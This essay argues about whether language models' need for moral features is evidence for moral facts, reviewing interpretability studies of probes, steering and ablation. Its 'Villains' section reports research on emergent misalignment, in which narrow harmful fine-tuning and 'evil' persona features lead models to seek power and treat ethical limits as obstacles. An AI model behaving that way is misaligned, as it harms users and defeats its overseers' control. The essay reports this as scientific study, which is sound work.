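P(*Y* | *N*, *M*) = P(*Y* | *N*)

Adding that the act was wrong wouldn't improve the prediction. Weak supervenience is enough for this, since the predictor only has to work in our world.

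If "best" means "most accurate, however large", premise 2 is probably false. If it means "most accurate for a given size", premise 2 may be true, but a defender then has to explain why the size of a computer should bear on what exists.

It would be a mistake to disbelieve in everything that an unlimited predictor would not need. Such a predictor could follow every molecule in a kettle without referring to temperature, and every nerve cell in the woman's brain without referring to her horror. By this standard, we would have to reject moral attitudes as well as moral facts.

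But a limited predictor can also need things that don't exist. Navigators who find their position by the stars treat them as points on an enormous sphere that turns around the Earth. The sphere doesn't exist, but navigators with only a sextant, a book of tables and a few minutes can't do without it.

Both shortcuts work because they track a regularity, which is the average speed of the molecules in one case and the Earth's rotation in the other. So if a predictor needs a shortcut because its capacity is limited, that is good evidence of a regularity, but much weaker evidence that whatever the shortcut seems to mention exists. If networks of a realistic size need moral features, the non-moral facts probably fall into a pattern that helps to predict people. A naturalist realist can propose that this pattern is wrongness, much as physicists identify the temperature of a gas with an average over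 its molecules. Robust realists can't say this, since they don't think wrongness is a pattern of natural facts. An error theorist will say the pattern is whatever people tend to condemn.

### What a moral feature stands for

Researchers call a feature "moral" because of the examples they used to find it, but the feature may represent something else those examples have in common. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, imagines researchers looking for the concept of a basketball in pictures where the basketballs are the only orange objects, so the direction they find may stand for orange. Passages about theft and betrayal likewise tend to contain victims, anger and the word "wrong". A feature found with moral examples may also be involved in other kinds of judgment. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features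 in Language Models*, found that the components behind moral verdicts in 14 models largely serve verdicts about rudeness and imprudence too.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt three conditions from Harding for a pattern of activity to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. Misrepresentation helps us choose between the labels "this is wrong" and "the writer will think this is wrong".

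Suppose a network is reading a planter's letter about a slave auction and its moral feature stays weak. If the feature stands for wrongness, the network has misrepresented the auction, but if it stands for what the writer condemns, the network has represented the planter correctly. Training won't strengthen the feature, because it penalizes only errors in predicting the planter's next word. But if the feature were strong and the network predicted that he would denounce the sale, training would weaken it. So if what a feature stands for depends on which errors training removes, this feature stands for the writer's attitude.

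A realist can reply that the feature may still carry information about wrongness, since most writers condemn torture and theft, which are wrong. That is true, but it would also carry information about anything else that correlates with condemnation. The misrepresentation condition is controversial, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out of its account of what representation requires.

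### Whose theory carries the commitment

By Quine's test, a theory is committed to whatever it quantifies over, but the parameters and hidden states of a network don't quantify over anything. The network does produce sentences, so we might look for its commitments there. In *The Mercurial Top-Level Ontology of Large Language Models*, Köhler and Neuhaus (2024) examined the commitments of text produced by an early version of ChatGPT. On their definition, a text is committed to a kind of thing if it logically entails that such things exist. But they don't attribute these commitments to the model, because a parrot trained to say "There are possible worlds!" would not thereby hold a view about possible worlds.

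They also found that the model contradicted itself. It gave national flags as an example of something both physical and abstract, but in the same session it classified a flag as physical and not abstract. Later models may be more consistent about flags, but a model that predicts both planters and abolitionists well will write "the sale was lawful and just" in one passage and "the sale was an abomination" in another, and we can't take both as its commitments.

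So the commitment has to be ours, and it depends on how we describe the network. If we say only that *h·v* is large when the network reads about the torture, and that this raises the probability of "Stop", we are committed to numbers at most. If we say that the network detects that people would condemn the torture, we are committed to people who condemn things. If we say that it detects that the torture is wrong, we are committed to the torture being wrong, since nobody can detect what isn't so.

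Studying the network can't settle which of these descriptions is right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that our explanations of networks always contain some theory of our own. For example, a popular tool for splitting hidden states into features relies on the assumption that only a few features are active at a time. Researchers' usual assumptions don't favour the realist either. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, reviewed two decades of research on what networks learn and found a strong tendency to treat learned representations as constructions that depend on the model, its data and its training.

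We should therefore reword Premise 1 to state that we have reason to believe in moral facts if our best account of people, and of why the network predicts them so well, requires such facts. Instead of serving as the theory, the network is now part of what the theory must explain.

### The objections to Quine, applied to networks

Melia's objection that numbers only label physical quantities applies readily to networks, because everything in them is a number. A feature strength of 3.1 doesn't mean 3.1 units of wrongness, and doubling the strength while halving the weights applied to it could leave the network's predictions unchanged. When we measure a ladder, we know that the number labels a length, but we don't know whether a moral feature's strength labels wrongness, disapproval or something else, which the realist was supposed to establish.

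Maddy's objection was that scientists rely on assumptions they don't believe, such as an infinitely deep ocean. A network may also use false assumptions to save space, perhaps by treating a town as if it had a single opinion of thieves. It doesn't help to reply that oceanographers can do without infinite depth, because a large enough predictor can do without moral features too. A defender could count a feature as indispensable if a network of limited size can't do without it, but then the town's single opinion would also count.

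We can apply Sober's comparison of rival hypotheses here. Let *O* be the observation that networks need moral features to predict people well. Let *H*₁ be the hypothesis that there are both moral attitudes and moral facts, and *H*₂ the hypothesis that there are only moral attitudes. On either hypothesis, people with moral attitudes will draw moral distinctions throughout their writing, and a network trained on that writing will learn those distinctions. So P(*O* | *H*₁) and P(*O* | *H*₂) are about equal, and *O* favours neither hypothesis, unless the realist can show that people's attitudes would have been different without the facts.

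Agreement among many networks doesn't strengthen the argument, because they learn from much the same text. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that the relations among moral directions in open models reflect the statistics of the text. Networks trained on the writing of a society that approved of slavery would also agree with one another.

A realist can reply, as Colyvan did to Sober, that *H*₁ explains more, but the argument then rests on explanation instead of prediction.

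### Barometers

A lighthouse keeper's only instrument is a barometer. When the needle falls, a storm usually follows. If someone takes the barometer away, her forecasts get worse, and they stay worse however long she practises without it. So she needs the reading and can't replace it, but it doesn't explain the storm. If she pushes the needle down with her finger, that doesn't cause a storm. A drop in air pressure explains both the reading and the storm.

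Freiesleben notes that networks exploit the effects of what they are predicting, and accidental correlations, as much as its causes. He mentions an image classifier that might tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that a network is like an oracle if we know only its inputs and outputs. Its track record may give us reason to believe its predictions, but it doesn't explain why they come true.

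Ablation can distinguish causes from signs, but only inside the network. It can show that a feature is a cause of the network's prediction about the woman who sees the boys torturing the dog, but it does not change anything about the woman herself. Similarly, painting over the barometer's dial would show that the reading is a cause of the keeper's forecast, but it would not change the storm.

To find out whether the wrongness of the torture is a cause of her shouting, we would like to change the wrongness, leave everything else alone and see what she does. Supervenience rules this out, because the wrongness can't change unless something non-moral changes too. Temperature raises the same problem, since nobody can change a gas's temperature while leaving every molecule as it was. But physicists agree on what temperature is, and realists have no such agreement about wrongness.

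Still, after watching the needle predict storms for years, the keeper would be right to think that it responds to something. Likewise, if a moral feature improves predictions across novels, letters and court records, it probably tracks something that shapes what people say and do. The obvious candidate is people's moral attitudes.

### The weaker conclusion

With attitudes in place of facts, and explanation in place of prediction, the argument runs as follows:

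1. We should believe in whatever our best explanation of what people say and do cannot do without.
2. That explanation cannot do without moral attitudes.
3. So there are moral attitudes.

This conclusion does follow from its premises. Daniel Dennett earlier made a similar inference, arguing that we are entitled to believe in beliefs and desires because explaining people in terms of them works so well. *The relevance of ontological commitments* (2014) quotes Viger's strong statement of the idea, that beliefs and desires are "as ontologically secure as electrons". Expressivists, error theorists and realists can all accept the conclusion, and realists will add that some of these attitudes are responses to moral facts.

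The argument still depends on several assumptions. One is that a limited network's need for something counts as evidence that the thing exists. The weaker conclusion, about attitudes, depends on this too, because an unlimited predictor could do without them. So anyone who accepts attitudes on these grounds can't dismiss moral facts merely because an unlimited predictor wouldn't need them. They need a different reason, such as that attitudes already explain everything moral facts would.

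Attitudes must also cause what people do, not just indicate it the way a barometer's needle indicates the weather. The evidence for this comes mostly from outside the networks. For instance, some people stop buying meat when they become convinced that eating it is wrong.

Finally, the feature has to track attitudes rather than the word "wrong" or the mention of a victim. One could check this by giving a network two accounts of the same slave auction, one by a planter and one by an abolitionist, that describe the events as similarly as possible and use no moral vocabulary. If the feature tracks the writers' attitudes, it should be much stronger in the abolitionist's account. If it is equally strong in both, it is tracking something about the auction itself, which might only be a physical detail such as the chains.

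## Whether language models need moral features

*Decoded but Unused* (2026) describes an experiment much like the slave-auction test, but with 100 morally fraught events from the fantasy wars in *Game of Thrones* and the Japanese series *Attack on Titan*. The researchers wrote three accounts of each event: one sympathetic to the person who acted, one condemning and one abstract. They gave these to two versions of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. Google had trained one version only to predict text and had trained the other further to follow instructions.

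A probe could tell sympathetic accounts from condemning ones about 92% of the time in the text-only version and 97% in the instruction-tuned one. Since both accounts describe the same event, the probe was detecting how the writer told it. The researchers then asked the models whether the actions were justified. In the instruction-tuned version, a sympathetic account raised the log odds of "Yes" over "No" by 12.18 on average compared with a condemning one, which multiplies the odds by about 200,000. In the text-only version the rise was 0.04, which could easily be chance. So the probe could decode the feature in both versions, but only the instruction-tuned one used it to reach a verdict.

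The text-only version had never learned to answer questions with yes or no, so this result may not show that networks have no need of moral features until people train them to give verdicts. It had learned to continue stories, and telling a sympathetic narrator from a hostile one probably helps with that, since the two will go on to write different things, though the experiment didn't measure this. The contrast also rests on a single pair of models, although sympathetic accounts shifted the verdicts of all ten instruction-tuned models tested.

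In 17 of the 100 events, the sympathetic account made the instruction-tuned Gemma less likely to say "Yes". In 15 of these, the narrator was the wrongdoer, for instance an abusive parent or a war criminal explaining himself. The researchers conclude that the model responds to the act and not to the narrator's attitude, which a realist would welcome. However, human readers also distrust a war criminal who explains himself, so a model that had learned readers' attitudes would respond in the same way.

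### Directions for care, loyalty and sanctity

Much of the research on moral features starts from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that people's moral judgments draw on several distinct concerns. The usual list is care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and some versions add liberty. The theory describes moral attitudes, so if a network has a direction for loyalty, the network distinguishes one of the things people care about, whether or not disloyalty is ever wrong.

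*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* reports six probes, one for each concern, on small open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Each probe had to tell moral sentences from neutral ones matched for length, structure and topic. All six reached 100% accuracy at some layer, but the test sets had only 8 to 16 sentences, so their true accuracy could be below 80%. They did nearly as well at the first layer, where a hidden state reflects little more than the words themselves, which suggests that much of their accuracy comes from vocabulary.

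The six moral directions are more similar to one another than are six non-moral directions, found in the same way for properties such as tense, topic and sentiment. The average cosine between the moral directions was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for the non-moral ones, where 1 means two directions are the same and about 0 means they are unrelated. The moral directions may share moral character, or they may share emotional charge, which moral sentences also tend to have. A set of matched sentences that are emotional but not moral could distinguish these explanations, but that control is still missing.

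These directions form early in training, and the model learns the distinction just from predicting text. In a model with random parameters, the probes did no better than guessing. They were right 73% of the time after 1,000 training steps and 97% after 5,000.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, went on to test whether models use such directions. They studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, half of them text-only and half instruction-tuned. For each of the five usual concerns they collected about 200 short scenarios and averaged the model's hidden states over them. They then subtracted the average for a contrasting set:

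*v* = mean(*h* for care scenarios) − mean(*h* for contrasting scenarios)

One of the contrasting sets contained breaches of social convention, so that a direction for care would not just be a direction for bad behavior of any kind. The researchers checked the directions on Reddit posts that people had labeled by moral concern. In every text-only model, all five directions separated posts with the matching label from the social-norm baseline, but often weakly. In the worst cases, a post with the matching label scored higher than a baseline post only a little more than 55% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

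Steering gave clearer results. Adding a multiple of the care direction to the hidden state made the model's answers to a moral questionnaire show more concern about care, and subtracting it made them show less. The answers shifted roughly in proportion to the amount of steering in 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral concern. Yu and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. In the Llama model they examined, care split into finer features, such as one group for physical suffering and another for emotional distress. Steering with the ten sparse features closest to a moral direction usually worked at least as well as steering with the direction itself.

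The models therefore use these directions. But the questionnaire asks fairly directly about care, loyalty and so on, so steering along a direction that represents only talk about loyalty might also shift the answers. Steering also can't show that a model needs a direction, because changing a direction can alter the answers even if the model could work without it.

### The same heads judge theft and bad manners

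When a language model completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", some of its components affect whether "justified" or "wrong" is more likely. Liga and colleagues point out that this prompt concerns a moral matter, calls for a judgment of someone's conduct, and contains the word "morally". A component that affects the answer could be responding to any of these properties.

To separate them, the researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in a word or two, where one version is better by some standard.

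| Kind of pair | What both versions are about | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | A child crying at the playground | Comforting | Mocking |
| Prudential | The tent, before a first camping trip | Inspecting | Forgetting |
| Etiquette | The host, on arriving at a party | Greeting | Avoiding |
| Aesthetic | The hedges outside a historic mansion | Trimming | Hacking |
| Epistemic | A surprising statistic, before citing it | Verifying | Trusting |

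Other pairs were descriptive and involved no judgment of anyone's conduct, such as a harvest after steady rain and one after severe drought. Five people rated 242 pairs without knowing what kind each was meant to be, and the researchers kept the 227 that the raters mostly saw as intended. Of these, 80 were moral, 107 belonged to the other four norms and 40 were descriptive. The raters scored how much each pair was a moral matter on a scale from 0 to 3. The moral pairs averaged 2.8 and the pairs for the other norms averaged 0.2.

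The researchers tested 14 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters each, and wrote down their hypotheses before running any model on the new pairs. In the main tests, each phrase ended in either "is morally" or just "is". A phrase's score was the total probability the model gave to 14 approving next words, such as "acceptable", minus the total it gave to 14 disapproving ones, such as "wrong".

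They then asked which attention heads carried the model's preference for the better version. An attention head is one of the units that make up an attention layer. For each pair *i* and head *h*, they ran the worse phrase with that one head's output copied from the better phrase, and recorded the change in score, *e*ᵢₕ. The head's share of the effect is

shareᵢₕ = |*e*ᵢₕ| / Σ |*e*ᵢₕ′|

where the sum covers every head *h*′ in the model. Shares are necessary because the raw effects mislead. In one small Llama model, 442 of the 512 heads had larger effects on moral pairs than on the neutral pairs used for comparison, which would make almost the whole network look moral. Nearly everything in the model had simply moved more on the moral prompts, whose wording also differed from that of the neutral ones.

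Using 73 separate moral pairs, the researchers had picked out the ten heads in each model that looked most moral. If these heads were specifically moral, they should carry a larger share for moral pairs, such as mocking a child, than for pairs about other norms, such as avoiding a host, but they did not. The ratio of their share on moral pairs to their share on the other norms was 1.00 when the prompt ended in "is morally", with a 97.5% confidence interval of 0.92 to 1.07. Without the word "morally" it was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), so they carried slightly less for moral pairs. They still carried four to five times as much as ten heads chosen at random, so they contributed in both cases.

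The models also relied on these heads for their verdicts. When the researchers replaced the heads' output with its average, the preference for the better version shrank by 23% on moral pairs and 28% on the other norms, with "morally" in the prompt. They repeated this on 400 one-sentence scenarios from the existing ETHICS benchmark, such as "I smothered the crying baby in my arms". Removing the ten heads reduced the difference in score between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37 to 39%, compared with 1 to 3% for ten random heads. The pattern was much the same in the half of the models that had never had instruction tuning, so a model can use evaluative information before anyone trains it to give verdicts.

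The result was less clear when the models had to choose between "Option A" and "Option B" and no evaluative word appeared. In that test, removing the ten heads did more damage than removing any of the random sets in only six or seven of the 14 models. Some models may choose the kinder act through a different mechanism.

The ten heads seem to help distinguish good from bad more broadly, including in events that are nobody's fault. Liga and colleagues added 58 descriptive pairs about luck, such as winning or losing the raffle at a village fair. Without the word "morally", the heads carried the same share for these pairs as for breaches of prudence or etiquette.

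The sparse features that looked moral seemed to respond largely to the word "morally" rather than to moral content. In one small Llama model, their average strength was 0.150 on moral prompts ending in "morally". Changing the last word to "typically" lowered it to 0.007, and ending neutral prompts with "morally" raised it from 0.001 to 0.096. On the new pairs, these features were 70 to 99% as active for phrases like "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as for moral ones.

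The models can usually identify which kind of norm is at stake. When the prompt ended "is a matter of", the standard they gave the highest probability matched the raters' choice 81 to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They also distinguished driving off with your child's seatbelt unfastened from driving off with your own unfastened.

To test whether verdicts depend on this knowledge, the researchers took the eight models of up to 3 billion parameters and estimated the direction in each model's hidden states that leads it towards moral words. They then removed that direction or replaced it with another standard's direction. In seven of the eight models, the preference for the better version of a moral pair fell by 2 to 11%. The preference on other norms fell by about half as much or not at all.

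### What a general mechanism does to the argument

If a model's need for something inside it is evidence of a matching fact in the world, then the ten heads are as good evidence for facts of etiquette and good taste as for moral facts, since the models need them equally for all three. But few people who think torture is wrong regardless of what anyone thinks would say the same about ignoring your host at a party. A moral realist therefore has reason to be suspicious of an argument that supports both conclusions equally well.

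Other experiments suggest that models conflate different kinds of goodness. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) asked models and people to rate sentences separately for grammar and morality. People's two ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05, while those of Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, had a correlation of 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10 for grammar, Qwen gave −3.77 to the grammatical sentence "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" and 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water in drought-stricken villages. Several models also valued a watch or a clock more highly when it appeared beside a good deed. The researchers suspect that this happens partly because people use the word "good" for deeds, meals and sentences.

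Cho and colleagues then tried to remove the moral direction. Ordinary ablation gave unreliable results, so they reversed the direction instead, replacing *h* with *h* − 2(*h·v*)*v*, which changes a strength of 3 to −3, for example. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, this lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68. The model's ratings of grammar and price became more accurate, and its ratings of things like the sizes of animals showed no consistent change. This shows that the model uses the direction in its ratings. It doesn't quite show that the model needs it, because reversing the direction gives the model misleading information, which could harm its ratings more than removing the direction would.

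*Decoded but Unused* offers some evidence for a more specifically moral route. In the instruction-tuned Gemma, the direction for a sympathetic account lined up with "Yes" against "No", "True" against "False" and "good" against "bad", but hardly at all with "cat" against "dog". Its output was therefore general, but its input was narrower. Glowing and scathing descriptions of food, music or the weather barely lined up with the verdict at the layer where moral accounts lined up with it most strongly.

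A realist can also reply that a shared mechanism can handle different subjects, as kitchen scales weigh both flour and sugar with the same spring. Perhaps the model represents "this is morally wrong" by combining a general representation of "bad" with information that the matter is a moral one. That fits what Liga and colleagues found. But then the specifically moral part of the need is only what the model loses without that information, which was 2 to 11% of its preference. The figure may be too low, because the ten heads and other parts of the network hold the same information, but as it stands it gives only weak support for moral facts.

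A general feature is less of a problem for someone who believes in normative truths of every kind, because they might expect one. Enoch's normative truths, for example, may well include truths about reasons to check a tent or verify a statistic. Losing a raffle is harder to fit in, because it is bad luck and not a failure to respond to a reason.

Someone who believes in attitudes but not moral facts can explain the whole pattern. People approve and disapprove of many things, and use much the same words for all of them. A model that predicts their writing will learn a general distinction between approval and disapproval, and a way to track what each attitude is about.

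### Villains

A model may also have to represent the moral character of whoever is speaking. Its training text comes from millions of writers and fictional characters, and it will predict a murderer's lines in a crime novel badly if it represents him as kind. Some of the best evidence that models represent moral character comes from an unexpected effect of training. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes a 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues that training a model further on narrowly bad material, such as insecure computer code, can make it behave badly in general. Bad medical advice can have the same effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

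One explanation is that the model already has features for bad characters, and that strengthening them is a quicker way to fit the new material than learning new vices. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found directions in a model's hidden states for several traits, including evil, and called them persona vectors. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), adding such a direction makes a model misbehave, and subtracting it suppresses the misbehavior. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the strength of the evil direction during an answer tracks how evil the answer is. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that these features exist before the harmful training, and reports that bad traits increase together.

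*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) tested sparse features of this kind in several open models. About 20% of the candidates made a model misbehave when the researchers pushed along them. Pushing along the strongest, in Google's Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% from harmful training. The features that changed most during harmful training were not especially likely to cause misbehavior when pushed, so a feature can be a clear sign of misalignment without doing much to cause it.

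Models clearly use these features, which are the best example so far of moral features that help predict what a person will say. Most of the ones that caused misbehavior involved seeking power and control and treating ethical limits as obstacles. The researchers call this pattern "evil," but these are facts about what a speaker wants and how he regards morality, and someone who doesn't believe in moral facts can easily accept them.

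The name "evil direction" may also be too broad. Fiction is full of villains who announce their contempt for ethics, but most people who do wrong don't talk like that. A courteous planter who thought slavery was lawful and kind would write letters about cotton prices and his children's health. Measuring how strong the evil direction is in such letters would be a useful test. If it is weak, the feature tracks a wicked way of talking, and the model can predict the planter well without representing what was wrong with him.

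### The experiment that is missing

The table gives the highest grade of need that each experiment supports, and what the models used or needed the component for.

| Study | What the researchers did | Grade | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* | Trained probes for six moral concerns | Decodable | |
| *Decoded but Unused*, text-only model | Trained probes for sympathetic and condemning accounts | Decodable | |
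| Yu and colleagues | Steered with directions and sparse features | Used | Answers to moral questionnaires |
| Cho and colleagues | Reversed a moral direction | Used | Ratings of morality, grammar and price |
| *Where is the Mind?* (reporting others' experiments) | Added and subtracted persona vectors | Used | Misbehavior |
| Liga and colleagues, ten heads | Replaced the heads' output with its average | Needed | Verdicts by any norm |
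| Liga and colleagues, moral category | Removed one direction | Needed, slightly | Moral verdicts |

"Needed" in the last two rows means something weaker than premise 2 requires. The premise concerns how well a model predicts what people say and do, but these experiments measured how strongly it prefers "acceptable" to "wrong" when it judges a phrase. Nobody appears to have published a study that erases a moral feature and then measures how much worse the model predicts ordinary text. Yu and colleagues ran a similar check and found that gentle steering left a model's score on a general knowledge test intact, but that shows only that a small change does little harm.

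Researchers could adapt Elazar and colleagues' method of deleting properties from hidden states. They would erase a moral direction at every layer, then compare the penalty before and after on novels, court records and online arguments. As controls, they would need to erase the usual random directions and also a direction for approval in general. Otherwise a large increase in the penalty might only show that the model's predictions depend on information about whether people like things.

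The result would depend heavily on the text used for the test. Most words in a novel are words like "the" and "said", which no moral feature helps to predict. Suppose one token in 200 depends on the feature, and erasing it cuts the probability of the right word there from 0.5 to 0.18. The loss at that token rises by about 1, but the average loss over the whole text rises by only 0.005, a tenth of the 0.05 threshold in the earlier example. The feature could look dispensable when tested on a whole novel but vital when tested on the chapter where the boys torture the dog. A fair test would report the loss separately for places where someone is about to praise, blame, punish or forgive.

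Showing that a moral feature is irreplaceable would also require retraining a model without the feature, which none of these studies did. Liga and colleagues found the same organization in all 14 of their models, which suggests that ordinary training reliably produces it. This doesn't show that a model prevented from learning that organization would predict people any worse. Such a model might use separate features for pain, anger, broken promises and bystanders' opinions.

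## Predicting what people do and judging what is right

Suppose a woman finds out that her brother has padded his department's travel budget by $20,000 with fake receipts. We could ask a language model whether it is right for her to report him, whether most people would say it is, or whether she will. Reporting him might be right, and most people might say so, but she might still keep quiet. A network might need a moral feature to answer one of these questions and not another, so anyone who argues from what networks need has to specify what the networks are predicting.

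In psychology, an injunctive norm is what people approve or disapprove of, and a descriptive norm is what people typically do. Robert Cialdini, Raymond Reno and Carl Kallgren wrote about these norms in a 1990 paper on littering, where the two can easily differ because people who think nobody should litter sometimes do. Both kinds of norm are facts about people, so slave auctions would fit both norms in a town that approved of them and held one every month.

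### Reporting a stranger and reporting a brother

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes an experiment on six language models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In every prompt, someone witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The crime is an assault, a fraud or a burglary, at one of four levels of severity. The mildest assault is a shove in a hallway, and the worst puts the victim in hospital with fractures.

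The researchers followed each story with one of three questions: "Is it right to report it in that situation?", "Do people report it in that situation?" or "Do you report it in that situation?" The model had to answer yes or no and give a reason. Each combination of question, severity and closeness had 27 variations in the crime and the wording, for a total of 3 × 4 × 4 × 27 = 1,296 prompts.

Every model had a median "Yes" rate above 0.9 when asked whether reporting the crime was right. When asked whether people report, the models answered "Yes" at an average rate of around 0.5, which varied a lot with the story. The rate rose with the severity of the crime and fell as the relationship between the witness and the offender got closer. The models' answers to "Do you report it?" were similar to their answers about rightness, with an average above 0.9. So the models predicted that people often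 protect their relatives, but they did not answer that way about themselves.

The reasons also changed with the question. In one story, a man's best friend breaks into a home and steals the valuables. OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting him was right because burglary harms people, but that people don't report in this situation because they are torn by loyalty to a friend. The researchers counted moral words in all the reasons using a standard dictionary, and loyalty words made up a larger share when the question was about what people do. The dictionary is crude, since it counts "company" and "player" as loyalty words, but a classifier that scores whole passages gave consistent results.

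A model that answers "Yes, it is right" in nearly every story can't use that answer to tell which witnesses will keep quiet. To predict silence, it needs other information, such as how close the witness is to the offender. A realist could object that a yes-or-no question hides differences of degree, and that keeping quiet about a stranger's crime may be much worse than keeping quiet about a brother's. That is possible, but the experiment didn't ask the models how wrong silence would be.

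The researchers treat "Is it right to report it?" as a question about the injunctive norm. But someone could think reporting was right while knowing that all her neighbors would call her a traitor. To find out what the models predict about approval, the researchers would have had to ask whether most people would say reporting was right.

The experiment also tested only what the models wrote, so it can't show whether they relied on internal moral features. Writing "Yes" in answer to "Do you report it?" is different from reporting anyone, and about 18% of the answers that DeepSeek's model gave to this question were unusable. The gap between rightness and predicted behavior reversed in one of the four tested versions of OLMo, an open model, which predicted that people report in 75% of cases but said that reporting was right in only 58%.

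The check against human answers was small, with four people judging 80 of the stories. The researchers wanted to know whether the models predicted behavior accurately, but they asked people whether each case *should* be reported rather than whether witnesses would report it. The models' predicted rates mostly rose and fell with these judgments, which might only mean that people and models both rate a beating as more serious than a shove. The average error was 0.23 according to the main text and 0.25 according to the appendix. Nobody measured how often real witnesses of these crimes report them, so we don't know whether a rate of about 0.5 is accurate.

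### How well models predict moral judgments

We know much more about how well models predict what people will say is right. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, had 727 Americans, representative of the country in age, gender and ethnicity, rate 144 short scenarios from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). Half the scenarios came from earlier research, so the models might have seen them in training. The researchers wrote the other half by changing morally relevant details of the originals, such as how much harm someone causes or whether they mean to.

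The models' ratings followed the average human ratings closely. The correlation ranged from 0.93 for GPT-3.5 to 0.97 for GPT-5, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. On the new scenarios alone, it was between 0.89 and 0.95.

The prompt for these ratings asked the models how ethical each scenario was and didn't mention Americans' opinions. The models' answers were still very close to what Americans say on average. We would expect this if the models' verdicts are in effect predictions of common moral attitudes. A moral realist might instead say that people and models are both mostly right about simple cases.

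A high correlation can also hide errors, because a model that rates everything a point too low would still have a perfect correlation. GPT-5 had the highest correlation, but a smaller model, Qwen-3-32B, made smaller errors. Qwen-3-32B's mean squared error was 0.57, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.75 points, compared with 1 point for GPT-5. By comparison, the averages from two random halves of the human sample differed by about 0.23 points, though this measure gives less weight to large errors.

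Averages leave out disagreement, which matters if we want to predict what a particular person will say. Researchers have often tried to reproduce disagreement by asking a model the same question hundreds of times, as if each answer came from a different person. The answers tend to be too similar. Dillion and colleagues measured the mismatch with the total variation distance,

TVD = ½ Σ |*pₖ* − *qₖ*|

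where *pₖ* is the share of people who gave rating *k* and *qₖ* is the share that the model implies. It is the proportion of people who would have to change their answer for the two distributions to match. Asking repeatedly gave an average distance of 0.61. When the researchers instead asked the models to estimate the mean and standard deviation of people's ratings, the distance fell to 0.33. The models therefore had information about how much people disagree that hardly showed up when they gave their own verdicts.

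Some mismatches come from how the models are tested. In 2025 Schröder and colleagues found that models did badly on reworded moral scenarios, one of which was "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten." Dillion and colleagues showed the scenarios to people, who found them confusing and gave widely varying ratings. Once the researchers accounted for both, the models did not do significantly worse on the reworded scenarios than on the originals.

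Predictions are less accurate outside the United States and much less accurate for individuals. Dillion and colleagues also used a survey of family values in 32 countries, published after the training cutoffs of the two models they tested. On its 36 multiple-choice questions, the correlation between predicted and actual national averages was 0.60 for GPT-4.1 and 0.50 for Llama 3.3. For Japan, GPT-4.1's correlation was only 0.34. They then gave Llama the age, sex, country, education, employment, religion and place of residence of 16,000 respondents and had it answer as each of them would. The correlation with the respondents' actual answers was 0.28, so the predictions accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the answers.

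When two respondents to a survey question disagree about, say, whether mothers of young children should work, the difference has to come from the respondents, because both were asked about the same thing. To predict the difference, a model needs information about the respondents, especially their moral attitudes.

### Whom should the car save?

Language models learn whatever moral information helps them predict, so it is hard to tell how much each part of it contributes. In a simpler model, we can add moral variables one at a time and measure how much the predictions improve. The best data for this came from the Moral Machine, a website that asked people what a driverless car should do when it has to kill one group or another. Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in 2018, after collecting about 40 million decisions.

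Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, modeled about 15 million of these decisions, in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Their first model gave each type of character, such as a girl, a doctor or a dog, a value *uᵢ*. The value of a group was the sum

*v* = Σ *uᵢlᵢ*

where *lᵢ* is the number of characters of type *i* in the group. The probability that someone saves the group on the left was

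P(left) = e^*v*ₗ / (e^*v*ₗ + e^*v*ᵣ)

where *v*ₗ and *v*ᵣ are the values of the left and right groups. If the left group is worth 1 more than the right one, the model predicts that 73% of people will save it. The researchers called this model "utilitarian," and it predicted 71.9% of decisions correctly.

They then added two principles. A group lost value if the car had to swerve to save it, and if its members were crossing illegally. The formula became

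*v* = Σ *uᵢlᵢ* + Σ *λₘfₘ*

where *fₘ* is 1 if principle *m* applies to the group and 0 if it doesn't, and *λₘ* is the weight of the principle, which the researchers estimated from people's decisions. Accuracy rose to 75.6%.

| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Principles against swerving and illegal crossing only | 63.0% |
| Values of characters only | 71.9% |
| Values and both principles | 75.6% |
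| Values and many further principles | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Always predicting the majority's choice in each dilemma | 80.4% |

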